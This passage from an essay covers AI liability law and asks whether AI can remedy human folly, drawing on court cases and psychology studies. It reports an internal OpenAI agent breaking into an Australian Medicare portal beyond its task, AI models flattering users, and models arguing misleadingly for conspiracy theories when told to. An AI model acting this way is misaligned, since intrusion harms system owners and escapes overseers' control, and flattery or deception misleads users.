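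In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had already settled with the victims' side, 67% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla's share of the compensation was about a third of the total loss of $129 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

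McGee could easily have avoided the crash by leaving the phone on the floor, which explains why he got the larger share but does not excuse the carmaker. If a company can predict that some drivers will stop watching the road, as Bainbridge's argument about monitoring suggests, it may be able to prevent many such crashes by changing one design, which is more expensive than telling each driver to pay attention but works better.

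The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in November, when Tesla again argued that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side says McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

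Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make better and safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both effects are possible. Damages equal to the harm should lead a company to take precautions that are worth their cost. Much larger damages could keep a product off the market even if it prevents more crashes than it causes, unless the company would otherwise escape paying for most of the harm it does.

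### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have been less willing to divide responsibility when a lawyer files a document citing cases that a chatbot made up. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited nonexistent precedents from ChatGPT and stood by them after the other side could not find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said that using a reliable AI tool for help was not improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

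When AI invents a citation, the user is clearly the one who can most easily prevent the error, because a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and it passed 1,000 cases in the first half of 2026. Not all of them ended in a penalty, and many involved people without a lawyer. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the count cannot show whether lawyers are becoming more careful. But the threat of a fine and public embarrassment has not been enough to make everyone check.

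### New rules in Europe, America and Britain

The European Union's revised product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. A victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complicated for her to prove a defect, a court can presume one once she has shown that a defect is likely. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

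The widow would have a much better claim under these rules. A maker can still defend itself in most countries by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But radiologists have long known that metal leaves streaks on scans, so this defence would probably fail. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt and does not help people whom a program wrongly refuses a loan or a job.

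A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence. If a victim proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

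The EU's AI Act is designed to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The requirements would apply from December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products with their own safety rules.

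In the United States, individual states have made most of the changes. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They are not automatically liable, and can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. Colorado has a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it divides liability for discriminatory automated decisions between developers and deployers based on how much each was at fault.

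Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the person using the system. When an approved self-driving system is in control, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. The car must give the person enough warning before they have to take over. The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road. Under an earlier law, an injured person can claim from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government still has to write many of the detailed rules, and it plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

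### Do oversight rules protect the public or the system?

Rules like Article 14 assume that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. In 2022, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that this assumption was mostly wrong. He argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer doubts about a program by pointing to the official who checks it. He also argued that they shift blame to that official from the people who chose the program.

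*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) makes a similar complaint about newer American rules and warns that oversight can become "procedural theater". A reviewer may have the right to overrule a program but face productivity targets that leave no time to do it.

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that a named reviewer gives people someone to appeal to. If a program denies a woman a housing benefit because it confused her with another tenant, she needs an official who can check her documents and reverse the decision. EU data protection law already gives people the right to contest many fully automated decisions and have a person intervene.

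This reply is convincing for appeals but much less so for routine approval. An official who approves 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each and little information that the program lacked. If he hears ten appeals instead, he has 48 minutes for each, and the woman has told him about the other tenant. But appeals help only people who know something is wrong and have the energy to complain.

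Green proposed that instead of simply removing the reviewers, governments should require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. This would make the agency's leaders responsible for the choice of system. A court could also examine the agency's justification and evidence, which would be more useful than the signature of the last person who handled the file.

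### Where jurors put the machine's share of fault

American juries often have to divide fault into percentages, as the Benavides jury did. They cannot assign any to an AI system, because it is not a legal person and has nothing to pay with. In a November 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame that people would otherwise assign to the AI.

The researchers asked 199 Americans to each act as a juror in two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI agent deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent of them gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

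One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and none to the AI. If the loss was $100,000 and the court reduced the victim's compensation in proportion to her fault, she would get $75,000. She would have got $90,000 if the juror had kept the first split and moved the AI's 15% to the company.

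How common this is depends on where the AI's share of the blame should go. If it should all go to the company, then some of it was misplaced in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. But that standard also faults jurors who simply scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, which is how American courts commonly reallocate the share of a party who cannot pay. Measured against proportional scaling, victims or users received too much blame in 27% of answers. The lower figure seems fairer, but even it may be too high, since people often change their answers when asked again, and the study had no group that answered twice without being told about the AI's legal status.

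Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. A victim could then collect all the compensation she is owed from either of them. This would protect her if blame moved to a user with no money, but not if it moved to her. In about a quarter of the answers that had blamed the AI, blame moved to the victim and the user's share did not change. The rule can also be harsh, because a company with 1% of the fault might have to pay for nearly all of the harm.

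Under such a rule, jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. To test this, the researchers explained various liability rules to some mock jurors and showed them how each percentage would affect the payments. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not heard about the thresholds. Real jurors, who meet the victim and argue with each other, might behave differently.

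### Paying and being to blame

Liability can compensate an injured person and give companies a reason to prevent further injuries, but it cannot settle who deserves moral blame, because legal rules are often designed to exclude what would matter most in judging that blame.

In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it could catch fire, and he said he would chance it. After the cottages burned down, his lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinary prudent man. The neighbour's loss was the same whether the farmer had ignored the danger or been unable to understand it, but most of us would blame him much less in the second case.

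Strict liability goes further and makes people pay even when they did nothing wrong. Conversely, a company that was at fault can settle a claim without admitting it, and its insurer may pay. Punitive damages are the main exception in civil law because they punish conduct. The jury that awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla was judging the company's conduct, but it also assigned most of the fault to the driver.

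Criminal law is supposed to express blame, so it usually requires a guilty state of mind. That makes it hard to apply when a machine does something nobody told it to do.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server without a password, read some of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

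OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later.

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so there was no dispute here about how to divide responsibility between them. Even so, it was unclear whether anyone had committed a crime. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent legally cannot have intention or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had any that the offence required. He thought this would be very difficult if the agent had acted in ways its operator neither directed nor foresaw. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes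 the same gap in criminal liability for any agent that goes beyond lawful instructions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), The Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties.

A civil claim for compensation would not have achieved much either. The government described the direct effects as minor, so its losses were probably little more than the cost of investigating and repairing an old portal.

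How well liability deters harm depends on how often people find out about it. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to tell the victims of such breaches, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so. Suppose that each intrusion by an agent does $1 million of harm, but victims learn of only one intrusion in four. A company that pays full compensation each time it is caught will pay an average of $250,000 per intrusion, so it has no financial reason to spend $300,000 on preventing one. A legal duty to report intrusions, with a serious penalty for failing to, would bring the company's expected payment closer to the harm done.

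In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including that it consider mandatory reporting and a new offence of failure to prevent harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit this offence if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent by either the model or the person who started it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The government plans to bring AI legislation to parliament in 2027.

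The outcome would then depend on what counts as reasonable steps. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented such hacks by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That would have stopped the break-in, but an agent cannot look up public statistics without a connection. A court might more sensibly ask why the company let an agent without the usual safeguards use the open internet, and why nobody noticed the break-in for almost two months. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

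## What a cure for folly would require

Making the farmer in *Vaughan v. Menlove* pay damages may have made other farmers more careful with their haystacks, but he had already ignored repeated warnings. A machine's estimate of the fire risk might have changed his mind, or he might have ignored that too.

Which of these would have happened depends on what was wrong with the farmer. The accounts of folly describe at least four failings: applying rules badly, lacking the right concept, not caring about the truth, and knowing better but carrying on anyway. It also matters whether we want a cure or a substitute. If a machine had moved the haystack overnight, the cottages would have survived, but the farmer would have been as foolish as before. That might have satisfied his neighbour, but only while the machine kept working and someone kept directing it to the right haystack.

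### Judging when to rely on a machine

Kant's physician knows the rules but cannot tell which patients they cover. A program that reads a patient's scan does that step for him, so he needs no further rule for applying the ones he knows. But someone still has to decide when to rely on the program. "Rely on it for ordinary scans" is another rule, and someone has to judge whether a given scan is ordinary.

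If the program has been right more often than doctors over thousands of scans, the hospital can decide once to follow it every time. The hospital then needs less judgement, because a committee with a month to think makes the decision instead of hundreds of tired doctors.

However, a program's overall record can be misleading about a particular patient. Suppose a program has read 10,000 scans, 100 of which showed metal implants. It was right about 9,850 of the 9,900 scans without metal but only 60 of the 100 with it. Its overall accuracy is 99.1%, yet it is wrong about two in five patients with implants. The hospital could break the record down by type of patient, but someone would first have to think of checking patients with metal implants separately. That requires seeing which differences matter, an ability Kant's physician lacks.

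*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists kinds of problem that calculation can't solve. Track records don't help with two of them either: those where the process changes over time, as when a hospital replaces its scanners, and those far outside past experience. Many of the decisions in books about folly are of the second kind. For example, Neville Chamberlain had no success rate to consult when he decided to appease Hitler.

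So a good record allows an institution to manage with fewer people of good judgement, but it still needs some. The physician's own judgement does not improve unless he learns from the program. He might learn by judging thousands of old scans, if the program showed him after each one whether he was right.

### Supplying a missing concept

Some people need an idea more than they need practice. Golob imagines several politicians dealing with drug addiction, and supposes that the best policy treats addicts as responsible for what they do without blaming them. Three of the politicians sincerely want to reduce the harm. Emma has never come across the idea of responsibility without blame. Doug has, but can think in those terms only with effort. Chloe understands it perfectly, but because of her religious convictions she always thinks about addiction in terms of shame.

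A chatbot could explain the idea to Emma in ten minutes and let Doug practise applying it. Chloe could already explain it herself. According to Golob, only Emma and, to a degree, Doug are stupid, while Chloe merely behaves as if she were.

Even Emma might not keep the idea for long if everyone around her thinks differently. Golob says that reforming Haig's army would have required someone to introduce a new way of thinking about war and make officers proud of it, because they were deeply attached to the old one. A machine can explain a new way of thinking, but officers get their pride mostly from other officers.

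A machine can also reinforce the wrong concept. Golob suggests that Chamberlain may have failed to grasp what fascism was and taken Hitler for an ordinary nationalist. An adviser trained on the diplomatic papers of earlier decades might have given him excellent summaries that made the same mistake. The hospital director who thinks of his emergency department as a production line runs a similar risk. If he asks a chatbot how to discharge stable patients faster, it can give him a good answer without mentioning that some illnesses take hours to become apparent.

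Golob also describes how a fashionable concept can displace a better one. He cites the philosopher Joseph Heath's complaint that Canadian activists, influenced by American debates, have begun to treat problems of immigration and ethnicity as problems of race. Golob takes no side, but if Heath is right, Canadians could gradually lose their fluency in the older terms, which suited their country better. Chatbots trained mostly on another country's writing could have the same effect on far more people.

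Researchers could easily test this by writing questions that rest on an unsuitable concept, like the director's, and counting how often a model points out the problem without being asked.

### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Mulligan's fools are harder to help, because they do not want to know. Believers in conspiracy theories seem likely to include such people. Many psychologists think that these beliefs meet a need, such as the need to feel in control or unique, and that believers therefore ignore contrary evidence.

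*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this on 2,190 Americans. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with the model about something else. In the first experiment, confidence fell by 21% among those who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. The difference was still there two months later. The effect was slightly smaller in a second experiment.

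Later studies have repeated the result in other settings. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found it for a much older kind of theory, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found it for theories about two events that were still in the news. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person, so the effect does not seem to depend on any special respect for machines.

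In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones lowered confidence. The table shows the average fall, in points out of 100.

| What the researchers changed | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
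| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change had a clear effect, though the experiment was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about six points. In a second experiment, with the newer model GPT-5.2, confidence fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 1.4 in a control group. A single message written for each person had roughly 79% of the effect of a conversation, so most of the benefit came from relevant facts rather than the back and forth.

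### Were they fools or only misinformed?

If facts changed these people's minds, many of them presumably cared about the facts. They had been unable to find good answers to their particular reasons for believing, and few friends or newspapers could have supplied those answers. On this reading, the AI corrected an error, and the believers were never fools in Mulligan's sense.

The psychologist Robbie Sutton, however, thinks the needs behind a conspiracy belief remain even when a chatbot weakens it. He told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that a conspiracy theory is like junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." Most participants did still believe their theory after talking to the chatbot. Sutton also told Semafor that the researchers confuse the cure with the cause. A treatment can relieve a problem that its absence didn't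 cause, as aspirin does with headaches.

He is right that a successful treatment does not reveal the cause. But if the hunger were still as strong, we might expect people to move on to another conspiracy theory. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants' average belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points.

There is some evidence that the conversation also works on people who care less for the truth. Twelve days after the first experiment, participants answered questions about whether they would give up a belief if the evidence went against it. The conversation had worked better on those who said they would, but it had still lowered confidence by about 12 points among people who scored well below average. It had less effect on people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, lowering their confidence by about 6 points.

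These participants had all agreed to take part, and they stayed for the whole conversation. The director who stopped opening the nurse's figures would have closed the chat window. *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) reports that on a public website where anyone could argue with the same kind of chatbot, the vast majority of visitors left before finishing. Most had probably come only to look, so this doesn't show that they were avoiding the truth. But the experiments don't show who would seek out such a conversation unprompted.

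The same method can also lead people to believe false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then told a model either to argue against it or to argue for it, with permission to lie. In the first experiment, people's confidence in the theory fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. People rated the misleading arguments as slightly stronger.

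Most of the misleading model's claims were true. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, so checking each claim would not have been enough. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it raised confidence in the theory by 4.6 points when arguing for it and lowered confidence by 11.0 when arguing against it. One of the four models in a later experiment, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

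So these people responded to what looked like evidence, which is better than ignoring it. But they could not tell good evidence from bad during the conversation, and nothing suggests that talking to the AI made them better at it. Whether they ended up closer to the truth depended on the instructions someone else had given the model.

### Advisers that flatter

Outside the laboratory, people choose their own advisers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were normally sycophantic, meaning that they flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Eleven models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In cases where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided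 with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder quotes one exchange in which someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A possible reason, given in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), is that the flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

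The experiment compared two kinds of AI and had no control group that talked to neither. Flattery may therefore have made people more stubborn, or the franker model may have made them more willing to apologise, which would be evidence that AI can help. The experiment measured what people said they would do and did not check whether they apologised. The companies have since replaced many of the models.

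People's preference for the flattering model is the most worrying part, because it suggests that those who most need a frank adviser will not pick one. The director who wants his prize could try several chatbots and keep the one that praises his waiting times. To protect his patients, the hospital would have to take that choice away from him, for instance by sending the nurse's figures straight to the board.

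### Binding people to their own better judgement

The doctor who knows she should open the images but goes for a coffee instead has all the facts and wants to do the right thing. Telling her again might help a little, but a discharge form that stays locked until she has opened the images would help much more. She might even ask for the lock, as Ulysses asked his sailors to tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

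Binding works by removing choices, which is a benefit when people would choose badly and a loss when the plan itself is mistaken. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the plan is right, *w* the share of those in which people would break it out of weakness, and *B* the harm done each time. In the remaining cases the plan is wrong. Let *d* be the share of those in which people left to themselves would notice and depart from it, and *L* the harm of being unable to. Binding is worthwhile only if

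p × w × B > (1 − p) × d × L

Suppose a hospital requires its staff to move every patient on within four hours, without exception, and that this is right for 95 patients in 100. If staff could make exceptions, they would needlessly break the limit for 19 of those 95, doing one unit of harm each time, so the strict rule prevents 19 units of harm. For each of the other five patients, keeping to the limit does 10 units of harm. Staff would have noticed four of them, so the rule causes 40 units of harm that staff would have avoided, about twice what it prevents. The locked discharge form is different, because opening the images of a patient who didn't need it does almost no harm.

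Allowing exceptions can make some binding limits worthwhile when they would otherwise do more harm than good. If staff may break the limit with a colleague's approval, and colleagues approve three quarters of the good requests and a quarter of the bad ones, the limit prevents about 14 units of loss and causes 10.

People with poor judgement have the most to gain from binding themselves to a plan, since they would rarely have noticed when to make an exception anyway. But they are also the most likely to choose the wrong plan. If the director who believes in his production line had software to enforce it, his doctors could no longer quietly keep a patient who worried them for another hour.

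Weakness of will can lead people to do the right thing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and despises himself for failing to do it. A machine that made Huck act on his considered judgement would have sent Jim back. Johnson and colleagues raise the same problem for whole societies. They warn that goals set in advance are likely to be badly specified or become obsolete, that a powerful AI pursuing the wrong goal could be hard to stop, and that building today's values into machines could hold back moral progress.

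Whoever has the power to lift a restriction must also be able to refuse to lift it. People keep promises partly because they fear for their reputations or would feel guilty, and Johnson and colleagues note that an AI may lack the emotions that make such promises credible. A model that tends to agree with its user would be a poor choice to guard the discharge form, because the doctor could easily persuade it to give her access.

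Folly is also harder to stop in governments because no higher authority can restrain them. Edmund Burke gave Parliament good advice about America in 1774, but it did not change its policy. The conspiracy experiments offer a little hope, because an AI could have answered each member's own reasons, while Burke could only make one speech to them all. But a good answer would not have been enough for members who had staked their careers on the policy. A legislature can give a court or an independent auditor the power to halt a failing programme, and an AI could supply the evidence, but politicians would have to create that power before they wanted to avoid it.

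### Machines that monitor their own reasoning

Johnson and colleagues think AI itself needs to become wiser. They describe wisdom as what people use when a problem has no calculable answer, and they divide it into two layers. The lower layer consists of rules of thumb and stories about how things tend to turn out. The upper layer is metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own reasoning. People use it to look for missing information, choose between conflicting rules, and check that the result is not absurd. In one example, a world-class heart specialist consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. "Trust your judgement" and "trust those who know more" are both sensible rules, and the specialist shows wisdom by recognising which one applies.

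A machine that could do this would help with Kant's problem. It could flag a scan that looks unlike those it learned from, even if nobody had thought of metal. It might also help the first director by prompting him to consider whether he really wants a faster queue. Johnson and colleagues propose training models first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act humbly, and scoring them on their reasoning as well as their answers. They admit that a human judge may favour a model's output for the wrong reasons. For example, a model could learn to express doubt about everything, which would not help a doctor. The test is whether it expresses more doubt in the cases it gets wrong.

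They also suggest that wise machines might be well-meaning, because people who monitor their own reasoning well tend to care more about the common good. This argument is weak, since the two traits may go together in people because of how we grow up and what we feel for each other, and a careful fraudster also monitors his own reasoning.

Their proposal is a plan for building machines, and no experiment has yet tested it on the people who would use them. They leave open whether wise AI would strengthen human wisdom or lead people to delegate their self-monitoring and lose the habit. A wise AI adviser would also have to compete with the flattering ones that people prefer.

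### Practising judgement

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argued in 2022 that we should worry about handing over decisions even if AI makes them more fairly than we do. They start from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to judge well, in particular situations, what makes for a good life. Aristotle thought people acquire it by practice and that using it is part of living well. A personnel manager who lets software choose the candidates practises less, and may become worse at judgments that no software handles, such as whether an employee in trouble deserves another chance.

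One objection is that the candidates matter too. If the manager used to turn people away unfairly, it seems selfish to keep her in charge for the sake of her development. Eisikovits and Feldman reply that people value both good results and the ability to judge, and that society should at least discuss the trade-off between them.

Some philosophers have since proposed a compromise for dealing with an imagined AI that surpasses us at everything. People should first reason through a question themselves, then compare their answer with the machine's, try to understand any difference, and usually defer to the machine where it is clearly more likely to be right. The philosophers think the first step is worthwhile even if the machine is right anyway, just as people still go for walks although cars are faster, because walking does them good.

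Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer works best if the machine is perfect. With an imperfect one, the user has to decide whose answer to trust, and people in experiments make mistakes when they do. Judging first also takes time, and the delay may harm the people affected by the decision. A patient with a bleed should not have to wait so that a doctor can improve her judgement. Doctors could train on old scans instead, as pilots practise in simulators, and judge first only when there is time to think.

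Susienka would reserve some of those decisions for people in any case. She argues that someone sentenced to life in prison is owed a decision by a person who understands what it means for that life, even if a machine would have reached the same verdict. People who hand over such decisions also lose some of their capacity to take responsibility. She concludes that there is a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and that the public should debate which ones. A foolish judge may still decide badly, so her argument is a reason to look for ways to make judges wiser as well as ways to replace them.

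### What a claimed cure must show

Anyone who claims that an AI system cures folly, rather than making up for it, should be able to produce the following evidence.

1. The people had the failing to begin with. Researchers should first give everyone the facts in plain form, and set aside those who then choose well, because they were only misinformed.
2. They choose better without the aid. Months later, on new problems and with the system switched off, they should do better than a randomly chosen group that never used it. The two-month follow-up on conspiracy theories comes closest, but it mainly tested the belief that the AI had already argued against.
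3. They choose well when the aid is wrong. If researchers plant bad advice, people should reject more of it than the comparison group does, without also rejecting more good advice.
4. They look for criticism. Given a free choice between a flattering adviser and a frank one, more of them should pick the frank one than before.
5. It works on people who would rather not take part. The results should count everyone who was offered the system, including those who refused it or left halfway.
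6. Their conduct changes. An apology that someone actually makes, or a policy that a director actually drops, is better evidence than a rating on a seven-point scale.
7. They can still correct a mistaken goal. Researchers should give some groups an aim that starts to do harm, and measure how long it takes before someone notices and has the power to change it.
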